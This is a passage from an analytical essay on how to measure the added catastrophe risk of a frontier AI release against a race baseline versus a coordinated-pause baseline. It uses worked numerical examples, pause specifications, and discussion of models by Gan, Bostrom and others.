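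Heron is equally dangerous in both calculations. If the other developers were racing instead, both results would rise by the same amount and still differ by 0.2 points. Anyone allowed to choose the terms of the pause after seeing the system can therefore change the result, so the assessor should write the terms down first.

### How well the parties would keep to it

It is tempting to assume that everyone obeys the agreement, because that makes the pause easier to describe. It also usually makes the pause safer than it would be, and so exaggerates the risk that a deployment adds. If *b* is the probability that someone seriously breaks the agreement, the risk under the pause is:

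**P(catastrophe | pause) = (1 − b) × P(catastrophe | kept) + b × P(catastrophe | broken)**

To use invented figures again, the risk might be 1 percent if the parties keep the agreement and 8 percent if somebody breaks it, perhaps because a secret project races ahead with little care for safety. If the chance of a serious breach is 20 percent, the risk under the pause is 2.4 percent. A deployment in a world with a 6 percent risk then adds 3.6 percentage points, whereas an assessor who assumed perfect compliance would have reported an increase of 5 points.

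Some breaches seem likely. Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly carries on while the rest pause could take the lead. Scher and colleagues worry most about countries outside their treaty and covert state projects inside it. They also deliberately leave a gap in the treaty's monitoring. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would go unmonitored and could reach the banned 10^24 operations in about two years, which the team considers too slow to be practical.

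Two versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme rely on the public and rival labs to notice violations. *Response to coordinated pausing* points out that a lab could deploy a dangerous model privately for a single client under a confidential contract, and that the people meant to enforce the pause would probably never hear of it.

The record of nuclear agreements is mixed. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without signing it, and North Korea acquired them after leaving. If one secret superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, a pause agreement with a similar record might not be good enough.

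An assessor can also make a case for high compliance. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers, and governments alarmed enough to sign a halt would have strong reasons to police it. The assessor has to base this case on the particular agreement, because a voluntary promise between companies and a treaty with inspectors call for different values of *b*. Some assessors may want to set *b* at zero because they are judging developers by what everyone ought to have done. They should say so, because the result is then no longer a forecast of how a pause would have gone.

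### A specification to fill in

The example entries below are for an imaginary assessment of a model due for release in January 2027. Other choices would be just as legitimate, but an assessor who leaves a row blank doesn't yet have a baseline.

| Term | What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The companies and states bound by the pause, and any important ones outside it | Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations; the US and China enforce the pause, and other states stay outside |
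| What stops | Separate answers for training, further training of existing models, release, internal use and research | Training above 10^25 operations, further training above 10^23 and new releases stop; internal use continues, except for research on more capable AI |
| Start | A date, and the treatment of models that are finished but unreleased | 15 January 2027; finished models stay unreleased |
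| Trigger | The event and who confirms it, or "none" | None |
| Length | A minimum and a maximum, or a range of likely lengths | Two to ten years |
| What ends it | The condition, and the rules that apply afterwards | Independent reviewers accept a safety argument for the next generation of models; developers then need a licence |
| Who decides | The body and its voting rule | A US–Chinese council, by consensus |
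| Compliance | The probability of a serious breach over the period of the assessment, with reasons | 15 percent over ten years, mostly from secret state projects |

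## Estimating catastrophe risk and lost benefits under a pause

After writing down the terms of a pause, an assessor can estimate how dangerous the world would be under it. Some risk would remain. People would keep using existing models, and criminals would keep misusing them. Countries outside the agreement could build more capable models, and parties to it could do so in secret. Unless the pause were permanent, developers would also eventually resume work and face the dangers that had made them stop.

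### Risk during the pause and afterwards

The simplest way to build the estimate is to split it at the moment the pause ends:

**P(catastrophe | pause) = 1 − (1 − d) × (1 − a)**

Here *d* is the probability of catastrophe during the pause, and *a* is the probability of catastrophe afterwards if none occurs during the pause. Suppose *d* is 1 percent and *a* is 4 percent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in both periods is 0.99 × 0.96, or 95.04 percent, so the total risk with a pause is 4.96 percent, or about 5 percent. These figures are illustrative.

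| Risk during the pause | Risk afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.96% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 4.48% |
| 2% | 4% | 5.92% |
| 1% | 2% | 2.98% |
| 1% | 8% | 8.92% |

If the risk is 1 percent during the pause and 4 percent afterward, doubling the later risk adds almost 4 percentage points to the total, while doubling the risk during the pause adds about 1. The later risk is also usually harder to estimate. Suppose an assessor can only narrow the risk during the pause to between 0.2 and 3 percent and the later risk to between 1 and 15 percent. Varying only the risk during the pause moves the total between about 4.2 and 6.9 percent, while varying only the later risk moves it between about 2 and 16 percent. Assessors should therefore put most of their effort into estimating the later risk, unless violations of the agreement make the pause itself dangerous.

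The example specification assumes a 15 percent chance of a serious breach. If the risk of catastrophe during the pause is 0.2 percent when the parties keep to the agreement and 5.5 percent when somebody breaks it, the average risk is about 1 percent, and more than four-fifths of that comes from breaches. A secret project could also still be ahead of everyone else when the pause ends, and that danger belongs in the estimate of risk after the pause.

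A background risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 1 percent over ten years, so each extra year of pause must lower the later risk by roughly a tenth of a percentage point to be justified on safety grounds alone. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) formalizes this trade-off to find when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, waiting adds background risk, while safety work lowers the one-off risk of the transition to superintelligence. The best time to deploy is when another year of waiting would add as much risk as it removed.

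A short horizon can badly understate the risk of a pause. If both the pause and the horizon last ten years, the estimated total falls from 5 percent to 1 percent because it leaves out the risk after development resumes. The actual risk hasn't changed, so the horizon has to run well past the end of the pause.

### What a pause does to later risk

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic briefly considers whether faster AI development makes the world safer or more dangerous, as part of examining its own influence on the industry. Competitors might train their models on Claude's outputs, which Anthropic forbids and tries to prevent, or learn its methods through leaks or by studying its models. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to AI, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to build more. Anthropic could therefore speed up less careful developers even if its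 own systems were safe.

A footnote gives three ways acceleration could raise the risk. Researchers would have less time to study systems that are advanced enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous. Developers would have fewer chances to test and improve their safeguards before AI becomes much more powerful. The rest of the world would have less time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it. A pause could ease all three problems if people used the time. A ban on all work with frontier models would waste some of that time, because safety researchers need to study those models.

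On the other side, Anthropic listed three ways in which acceleration could lower the risk:

- Democracies may keep their current lead over authoritarian states.
- Developers are more likely to build highly advanced AI with something like today's methods, which mostly avoid the kinds of training that Anthropic considers likeliest to produce dangerous goals.
- Highly advanced AI is more likely to arrive before computing hardware is as plentiful as it could be. Very plentiful hardware could make later progress even faster and worsen imbalances of power.

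Anthropic concluded that the net effect "isn't obvious" and called these dynamics meaningful caveats to its findings of low risk. It has a commercial interest in leaving the question open, but its list is fair to both sides. However, the list doesn't include estimates of how large each effect is, and an assessor can't just reverse it to describe a coordinated pause. Democracies don't lose their lead if the pause also binds authoritarian states and they comply, and hardware may not become more plentiful if the pause also limits chip production.

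Where chip production continues during a pause, it creates a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that builds up while developers can't use it to train more capable models. The economist Li Gan has published two formal models of how large its effect could be. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan assumes that a developer's computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months.

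Suppose developers pause for a year at the start of this period. Their computing power quadruples in that time, and they then resume devoting the usual half of it to research. Gan's equations imply that they would make the same progress in about 11 months, so the pause would delay the final stage by only about five months. A two-year pause would delay it by about a year, and the takeoff would last only six or seven months. Safety researchers would gain time during the pause but have much less time to react once dangerous systems began to appear.

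Extra hardware can also make the later period safer. Gan points out that a developer that starts a year late can follow the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. Whether developers use the extra hardware for speed or safety depends on the rules after the pause. A rule that simply lets them resume carries quite different risks from one that limits them to their old pace. Better algorithms pose a similar problem because they accumulate during a pause that doesn't restrict research.

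A pause would also give weaker developers time to catch up, which affects the risk after it ends. Gan cites estimates from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Anyone outside the agreement who kept working through a five-year pause would probably be well ahead by the end. Within the agreement, weaker developers might reach the permitted level and wait there, so more developers would be racing when the pause ended.

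*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how adding competitors changes the risk of catastrophe. In this second model, each developer is more likely to win the market if it arrives early, but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing developers, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. The starting assumptions are very pessimistic, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

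Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes several other ways a pause could backfire. Frontier work might shift to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. A national security exemption could move it from civilian laboratories to armed forces, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Accusations of cheating might start a conflict. If the pause came too early and people decided it had been pointless, they might refuse another when they needed one. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, and several depend on the terms of the pause.

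An assessor can combine such effects by starting with the risk from reaching the next dangerous level of AI without extra preparation and multiplying it by a factor for each effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that this risk is 6 percent, that safety research and regulation during the pause halve it, that faster progress on resumption raises it by a fifth, and that additional competitors raise it by a tenth. The later risk is then 6 × 0.5 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about 4 percent, as in the example above. But if the preparation lowers the risk by only a tenth, the later risk is 7.1 percent, and the pause has increased the risk. This method treats the effects as independent, which they may not be, but it requires the assessor to estimate how much the extra time would help.

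### Evidence on how delay changes risk

No industry-wide pause has happened, so nobody has observed how one changes the risk of catastrophe. Much of the recent quantitative work consists of formal models, whose estimates of how much delay helps depend largely on their assumptions.

In Gan's model of racing, three developers each put half of their computing power into making AI more capable and 5 percent into safety. The takeoff lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule sets the share of computing power that all three use for capability research so as to maximise their joint interests, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 6 percent. This rule allows only 0.06 percent of their computing power to go to capability research, which is close to a pause. If the rule may delay the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months, the probability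 falls only to 47 percent.

On these figures, a one-year delay helps a good deal and one of four years or more helps far more, but Gan presents the figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the benefit of delay is indirectly based on the same example. The project judged that the risk would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan chose a value for the productivity of safety research that reproduces this judgment. With that value, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds.

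The conclusion reverses if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's model, training stronger systems and using existing ones both carry risk, and a pause removes only the training risk, for as long as it lasts. Without progress on safety, waiting only exposes the world to existing systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow developers down. The model also leaves out foreign rivals and secret projects, so the 6 percent figure applies to an agreement that everyone joins and keeps.

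An assessor therefore most needs to know how productive safety research is, but Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this productivity in units of risk. In the paper's scenario, suppose a regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1 percent a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. The final system is about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17 months. Because the takeoff may last up to 30 months, no policy could meet both limits if the true productivity were less than 57 percent of the assumed value.

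Bostrom assumes instead that the productivity of safety work changes over time. Before superintelligent systems exist, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which techniques will carry over. Once they have a superintelligent system, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Progress is therefore rapid for a few months and fairly fast for about another year, then slows again. If this is right, a pause that starts when the dangerous system is ready but not yet in use would improve safety more per month than one that starts today. But the parties might wait too long, and, as Gan observes, a late pause can't undo harm that earlier systems have caused.

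The AI Futures Project's 40 percent is a judgment by forecasters about a world with strict regulation. It is closer to a forecast conditional on a pause than anything derived from the equations, but strict regulation and a pause are different policies. The group also advocates slowing down. It wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, describe the plan as about a decade of slower and more transparent development. The forecast may still be right, but an assessor would want to know what people with other views expect from the same policy.

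An expert who puts the overall probability of catastrophe at 10 percent may have averaged over worlds with and without a pause agreement. It is better to specify the pause and ask for two estimates: the risk during it, and the risk afterwards if no catastrophe has happened by then. It also helps to ask how much each expert thinks a year of safety research would achieve, because two experts can agree on the total risk while disagreeing about nearly all the assumptions behind it.

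### What a pause would cost

A pause also postpones the benefits of more advanced AI. Existing models would probably remain available, so the loss is only what newer ones would have added. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates part of this loss, the value of AI services to customers. Under one policy in the paper, developers first devote all their computing power to safety for a set period, then follow the usual path of development. In the version designed for the least productive safety research the policy can cope with, customers lose all of this value over the first two years and 13 percent of it over five years, while the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75 percent. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers spends 7.5 months on safety first, and they lose 4.1 percent of the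 five-year value.

Bostrom considers a much larger loss, the lives that a pause might fail to save. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette.

The paper's simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With *x* as the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy when:

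**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

Never launching is an extreme alternative, so Bostrom also models a temporary pause, during which safety work lowers the risk of failure. If that work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, and a person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any year before the launch, as the model assumes, waiting is worthwhile until the risk of failure has fallen to about 19 percent. Below that level, the yearly reduction in risk no longer outweighs the chance of dying before the launch. The best delay is therefore only eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and more than nine years if it starts at 50 percent.

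Several of Bostrom's extensions favour waiting longer:

- If people value the near future more than the distant future, the centuries of extra life count for less. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the best delay from a starting risk of 20 percent rises from eight months to 2.6 years.
- If an extra decade means less to somebody who already expects to live for centuries, gambling a normal lifespan on a very long one becomes less attractive.
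- If medicine lowers death rates before superintelligence arrives, people can afford to wait. Bostrom works out the effect of such a breakthrough but not how likely it is.
- If developers can test a finished system, they should let the launch date depend on the results. In most of Bostrom's scenarios this means a delay of months or a few years.

Other changes shorten the delay, such as a much better quality of life after launch or a rise in death rates before it. Bostrom advises, with many reservations, moving quickly towards the necessary capabilities and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

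The basic model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives an average of 40 years of remaining life. This simplification makes short delays look more harmful than they are, because real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply in old age. The 170,000 daily deaths come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population, less than a third of the rate in the model. With this lower rate and the rest of the model unchanged, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6 percent, rather than 19 percent. From a starting risk of 20 percent, the best delay would be several years instead of eight months.

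The 62 million deaths are also an upper limit on the lives lost to a year's delay, because the figure is based on the assumption that superintelligence arrives exactly a year later, works safely and ends all deaths at once. If developers made up more than half of the lost time after a pause, as they would in Gan's scenario, the upper limit would be below 30 million. That is still a very large number, so an assessor who reports a lower risk under a pause should also report, as a separate quantity, how many lives the delay could lose. Bostrom's paper defines "catastrophe" as the death of everyone, a far higher threshold than the Californian law's. It doesn't estimate the risk of a launch, but takes that risk as given and works out when people should accept it.

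### Whose lives count

Bostrom's result depends on counting only people who are alive today. On that view, a catastrophe that kills everyone is bad because eight billion people lose the rest of their lives, and the absence of later generations doesn't matter. If future generations count as well, even a very small reduction in extinction risk can justify a long delay. Bostrom reached that conclusion in 2003. He cites it in the new paper but leaves the question of timing from that point of view for later work.

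The restriction to existing people annoyed several readers. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it telling that Bostrom chose to publish this half of the analysis first, and worries that policymakers will take the results literally. Bostrom could reply that the results merely follow from certain assumptions, even if readers came away believing that it is right to hurry. Bostrom's paper announces the restriction in its subtitle and says that it doesn't support any particular policy. But it also says that surgery is the appropriate analogy, without adding "if only existing people count".

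A related objection is that even existing people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. One commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, and that a preference for humanity's survival belongs in the separate analysis of extinction risk. The second answer concedes that the calculation of existing people's interests omits this preference. If most people alive today care strongly about whether humanity survives, the calculation is incomplete on its own terms.

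How strongly people care about future generations is disputed. Another commenter argued that falling birth rates and weak action on climate change show little concern for distant generations, and cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest terms, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. A critic of the paper replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that almost any politician would consider universal infertility a catastrophe even if everyone alive remained happy. Both could be right, since people may care about humanity's survival without giving each future person the same weight as a living one. An assessor could then accept a longer delay than Bostrom's models suggest without having to accept an arbitrarily long one.

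The same critic argued that if earlier generations had considered only themselves, they could have used this argument to justify gambling everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity might not have survived to the present. Bostrom replied that the view is only one part of a sensible moral outlook and is worth studying separately.

Haggstrom's remaining objection is that a company launching superintelligence makes the choice for everybody, whereas a patient chooses whether to have risky surgery. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree to a launch, but not unanimity, since requiring that would amount to a permanent ban. Binder's model suggests one reason to require such broad agreement. People who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole, so a launch date that suits the people making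 the decision may be too early for everyone else.

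## Calculating the difference, and why almost every deployment looks harmful

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has trained a new frontier system, and its competitors are still racing. If the developer withholds the system, the probability of catastrophe over the chosen period is 10 percent. Under a coordinated pause it would be 5 percent, roughly the sum of a 1 percent risk during the pause and a 4 percent risk afterwards. The developer could release any of three versions. A careful version would lower the risk from 10 percent to 9.8 percent, perhaps by drawing customers away from more dangerous products. A neutral version would leave it at 10 percent, and a reckless one would raise it to 11 percent.

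| System | Risk if released | Added risk against the race | Added risk against the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9.8% | −0.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Neutral | 10% | 0 points | +5 points |
| Reckless | 11% | +1 point | +6 points |

If a developer refuses to add any risk relative to the race baseline, it can release the careful or the neutral system but not the reckless one. If it measures risk from the pause baseline instead, it has to withhold all three.

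### The shared difference

The two columns of results are always the same distance apart. Adding and subtracting the risk of the race without the deployment shows why:

**added risk against the pause = (risk with the deployment − risk of the race without it) + (risk of the race without it − risk under the pause)**

The first bracket is the added risk relative to the race baseline. The second is the shared difference, 10 − 5 = 5 points. This difference doesn't depend on the risk with the deployment, so it is the same whichever version the developer picks.

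Adding 5 to every result doesn't change their order. The careful system is still the safest of the three and still 1.2 points better than the reckless one, so an assessor who only has to choose between designs doesn't need to estimate the risk of a pause. The shared difference matters when the assessor compares a result with zero, because it is usually much larger than the effect of any single system.

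The same calculation would make opening a bakery look harmful. If a bakery opens tomorrow and the developers keep racing, the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent, which is 5 points higher than under a pause. The bakery isn't to blame for that difference, since it would have opened under a pause too. A developer is in a different position because a pause requires it to hold back, but that doesn't settle how much of the 5 points it is responsible for.

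To pass against the pause baseline, a deployment has to bring the risk of the whole race below the risk under the pause. As a proportion:

**required cut = 1 − (risk under the pause ÷ risk of the race without the deployment)**

The required cut here is half. A harmless system that doesn't change anyone else's behaviour makes no cut, so it counts as neutral and fails by 5 points.

Some published estimates imply an even larger cut. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent if strong international cooperation allows ten years of extensive safety work, and at 75 percent if developers make almost no effort to prevent one. The difference is 68 points, so a deployment in the second case would have to remove more than nine-tenths of the risk to match the first. Developers today are probably not that careless. If the takeover risk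 in the present race were 20 percent, the shared difference would be 13 points and the required cut would be 65 percent. Greenblatt's estimates are one researcher's judgements and leave out catastrophes other than takeover. The cooperative plan is also a slow, controlled advance towards powerful AI rather than a halt.

Better-known forecasts are harder to use. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and Amodei a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". The two figures describe different outcomes, and each may average over worlds with and without a pause. If a figure does, and the forecaster thinks a pause would reduce the risk, their estimate for a continued race must be higher than that figure.

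### How much the result depends on the pause

Varying only the risk after the pause moved the earlier estimate of total risk under a pause between about 2 and 16 percent. At 2 percent, the careful system adds 7.8 points of risk, and at 16 percent it reduces risk by 6.2 points. Choosing the careful system over the reckless one changes the result by only 1.2 points, while the estimate for the pause can change it by 14. The claim that the careful system "adds 4.8 points" therefore depends mostly on a forecast of how a pause would have gone.

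The uncertainty is less serious if the same assumptions drive both estimates. Suppose AI is harder to control than the assessor thought, and this doubles the risk of the race to 20 percent and of the pause to 10 percent. The difference between them doubles to 10 points, but a deployment still has to halve the race's risk to match the pause. An assessor should therefore estimate both risks using the same assumptions about how dangerous the technology is, instead of taking each estimate from a different expert.

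A single total can also hide how careful a developer has been. Compared with the pause, the reckless system adds only a quarter more risk than the careful system, although the reckless system raises the risk of the race and the careful one lowers it. If a regulator charged developers in proportion to these totals, the reckless developer would pay 25 percent more than the careful one, which may be too little to encourage spending on safeguards. If the regulator rejected every system with a positive total, developers would gain nothing by being careful. Reporting the two brackets separately avoids this problem.

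A pause baseline with a fixed start date keeps a gradual build-up of risk visible, even when a single developer causes it. As *marginal risk is bs* points out, a developer can shrink the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. The reckless system's extra point, for example, could arrive in ten updates of 0.1 points each.

### Two changes at once

The pause and the race with the deployment differ in what this developer does and in what all the others do. To separate the two effects, an assessor needs a fourth probability, the risk if this developer deploys while the others pause. For the careful system, this risk might be 5.4 percent.

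| | Others race | Others pause |
|---|---|---|
| **This developer deploys the careful system** | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| **This developer holds back** | 10% | 5% |

The careful system lowers the risk by 0.2 points if the others race but raises it by 0.4 points if they pause. Suppose its own danger adds 0.4 points in either case. During a race, it also draws users and investment away from worse systems, which removes 0.6 points. Under a pause, there are no worse new systems to displace, so only the added 0.4 points remain.

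Each difference in the table answers a different question:

| Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 − 10 | −0.2 points | What does this release change while the others race? |
| 5.4 − 5 | +0.4 points | What would it change if the others were pausing? |
| 10 − 5 | +5 points | How much does the others' racing add if this developer holds back? |
| 9.8 − 5.4 | +4.4 points | How much does the others' racing add if this developer deploys? |
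| 9.8 − 5 | +4.8 points | How much worse is the race with this release than a pause by everyone? |

The total of 4.8 points can be split between the developer and the others as −0.2 + 5 or as 0.4 + 4.4, depending on whether the assessor changes the others' behaviour before or after the developer's. The arithmetic doesn't determine which order is right. If the race will continue whatever the developer does, only the −0.2 describes the effect of its decision. The +0.4 is the relevant figure for a developer tempted to break an agreement that the others are keeping, or for a regulator considering an exemption.

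Anthropic's policy covers a situation similar to the second one. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, the policy requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed. A company with such a lead can't defend a release by arguing that it would displace an equally powerful and more dangerous rival.

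The risk is 5.4 percent only if the other developers keep pausing after one breaks the pause. If the release had a one-in-ten chance of restarting the race immediately, the risk would be 0.9 × 5.4 + 0.1 × 9.8, or 5.84 percent, and the release would add 0.84 percentage points instead of 0.4.

The fourth probability can also distinguish systems that otherwise look identical. A second system might bring the race's risk to the same 9.8 percent by displacing very dangerous products, despite being fairly dangerous itself. It would tie with the careful system against both the race baseline and the pause baseline. But if it were deployed while the others paused, it might bring the risk to 5.9 percent, compared with 5.4 percent for the careful system.

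In some cases neither of the developer's own differences shows any harm. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where unprotected exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Protection at the fifth mine makes no difference if the other four all fail to protect the worker, because those exposures are already enough, or if the other four all protect the worker, because one exposure isn't enough. Both of the fifth mine's own differences are therefore zero, yet the worker gets cancer if all five mines fail and stays healthy if all five take precautions. Only the comparison that changes every mine's behaviour shows the harm, and that comparison alone doesn't determine each mine's share of it.

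### Deployments that pass

A deployment passes against the pause baseline if it lowers the race's risk by more than the shared difference. This can happen if the pause itself is dangerous. With a 12 percent risk under the pause, the shared difference is −2 points, and all three systems pass, including the reckless one. The pause baseline still doesn't distinguish between the systems, but the result now favours the developers.

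The careful system could still fail even if the pause went worse than expected. If the later risk were 8 percent instead of 4, the total risk under the pause would be about 8.9 percent, and the careful system would fail by about 0.9 points. It would pass only if the later risk exceeded about 8.9 percent, which might happen if a secret project gained a long lead or the pause ended in a much faster race.

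A deployment can also pass if the race is barely riskier than the pause. This is most plausible over the first few months, when a pause that leaves current models in use may not differ much from the race. If the race carried a 0.10 percent risk over that time and the pause 0.09 percent, a system that cut the race's risk by a fifth would pass. Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" may not justify such small figures over a longer period. Mowshowitz notes that the company's August assessment of misalignment covers only present models, including the ways they might corrupt later ones. Over ten years, most of the shared difference could come from systems that nobody has built yet.

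Otherwise, the deployment has to make other developers' systems much less dangerous. Its own safety won't be enough, as an example in the comments on *marginal risk is bs* shows. Two developers produce an 86.4 percent risk of catastrophe, and a third like them adds 2.88 points. Suppose instead that the third is certain to make its system safe and, as the example assumes, that a safe system prevents later disasters if it arrives first. The third developer still has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, and all those that succeed are equally likely to be first. The risk then falls to about 59.5 percent. That is a large reduction, about 27 points, but the deployment still looks harmful compared with a lasting pause in which nobody builds such a system.

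Other developers may also copy a careful company's methods. Anthropic hopes to develop safer practices, make them cheap enough for a competitive company to use, and pass them on. It cites two methods that are now widely used: Constitutional AI, a way of training models on written principles, and Petri, an open-source tool for checking their behaviour. But a method can be widely used without greatly reducing the risk of catastrophe. If such methods removed 60 percent of the risk wherever developers adopted them, the adopters would have to account for five-sixths of the race's risk for the total to fall by half. The most careless developers probably account for a large share of that risk and may be the least interested in adopting the methods. The first bracket also has to include any acceleration the deployment causes, which could cancel part of the gain.

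A system can help bring about a pause and still add risk compared with a baseline in which the pause has already happened. Suppose the careful system has a 30 percent chance of persuading the others to pause while it remains in use. The risk is then 0.7 × 9.8 + 0.3 × 5.4, or about 8.5 percent, which is about 3.5 points above the 5 percent baseline. Even if the system were certain to persuade them, it would add 0.4 points. To avoid adding risk, it would also have to make the pause safer, for example by helping inspectors find secret training runs. If that brought the risk under the pause down to 4 percent, the system would need about an 83 percent chance of bringing the pause about.

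Finally, the pause might permit the system. The baseline then includes the release, as in Heron's case, so it is 5.4 percent instead of 5. The race with the careful system is still 4.4 points more dangerous than the pause, but that difference comes entirely from what the others are doing. A narrow system for medical research, which even MIRI's proposed halt would probably allow, is like the bakery in this respect. If a system would exist in both worlds, a positive result is no reason to withhold it.

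### Adding the benefits

A system that adds catastrophe risk may still be worth releasing. One way to put benefits and risks on the same scale is to ask how large a rise in the probability of catastrophe the benefits would justify:

**net benefit = largest rise in risk that the benefits would justify − added risk**

Suppose each of the three systems is slightly more useful than whatever customers would have used instead, and the assessor would accept an extra 0.3 points of risk for that. Those 0.3 points are the benefit against the race baseline. Against the pause baseline, the assessor also has to count what the race as a whole provides, such as earlier medicines and cheaper services. The value of those benefits is open to dispute, so the table uses a low and a high figure.

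| System | Net benefit against the race | Against the pause, if racing's benefits justify 2 points | Against the pause, if they justify 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | +0.5 | −2.5 | +3.5 |
| Neutral | +0.3 | −2.7 | +3.3 |
| Reckless | −0.7 | −3.7 | +2.3 |

All three systems fail against the pause with the low value and pass with the high value. Even the reckless system, which fails against the race, passes against the pause with the high value, so the pause baseline is not always stricter once benefits count. The careful system passes if the assessor would accept more than 4.5 points of extra catastrophe risk for the benefits of racing, so two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the release.

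Measuring the benefits from one baseline and the risks from the other gives a meaningless answer. If the assessor credits the reckless system with the benefits of the whole race, at the low value, but counts only the 1 point of risk that the system adds to the race, its net benefit appears to be +1.3, a figure that neither baseline gives.

The benefits of racing are smaller than the benefits of AI, because a slower world would have AI too. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario behind its plan for a slowdown, people's average real wealth still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, mentions that world output could double every year during a slowdown. These projections come from people who advocate slowing down, and a strict halt to frontier development would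 leave much less growth. An assessor who accepts the projections would value racing less than one who assumes that a pause means going without advanced AI, though the lives that might be lost to a delay would raise its value.

Anthropic's cost-benefit test measures benefits against a baseline in which other developers keep racing. In its February report, the company counts only the effects it adds beyond those of the industry as a whole. It mentions discounts of 70 to 75 percent for non-profit organisations and scientific tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. Many of those users could have used a competitor's model instead, so the benefit against the race baseline is only how much better Anthropic's model is than the competitor's. Against a pause, the benefit is the improvement over whatever models the pause leaves in use, which may be larger.

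One of the main benefits claimed for deployment would be smaller when measured against a coordinated pause. Anthropic argues that if it stopped being a frontier company, it would lose a hard-won opportunity to influence safety practices and inform policymakers. But if all the developers stopped together and kept to the agreement, Anthropic could keep its place among them without releasing anything.

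## Deciding whether a world that did not come about can be the baseline

The pause baseline and the race baseline are both hypothetical. The easiest objection to the pause baseline is that no pause took place, but a company that releases a system also never sees the race baseline, in which it held back. An assessor therefore needs a reason to prefer one baseline to the other. Philosophers have looked for such a reason in the definition of harm, and courts and regulators have had to choose comparison worlds in practice.

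### Harm and the closest world

On the most widely held philosophical account of harm, the counterfactual account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives a more exact version, in which an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. The closest world is the one that differs from ours as little as the event's absence requires. If a thief takes your bicycle, the closest world without the theft is one where the bicycle is still outside and you ride it home, not one where nobody ever steals.

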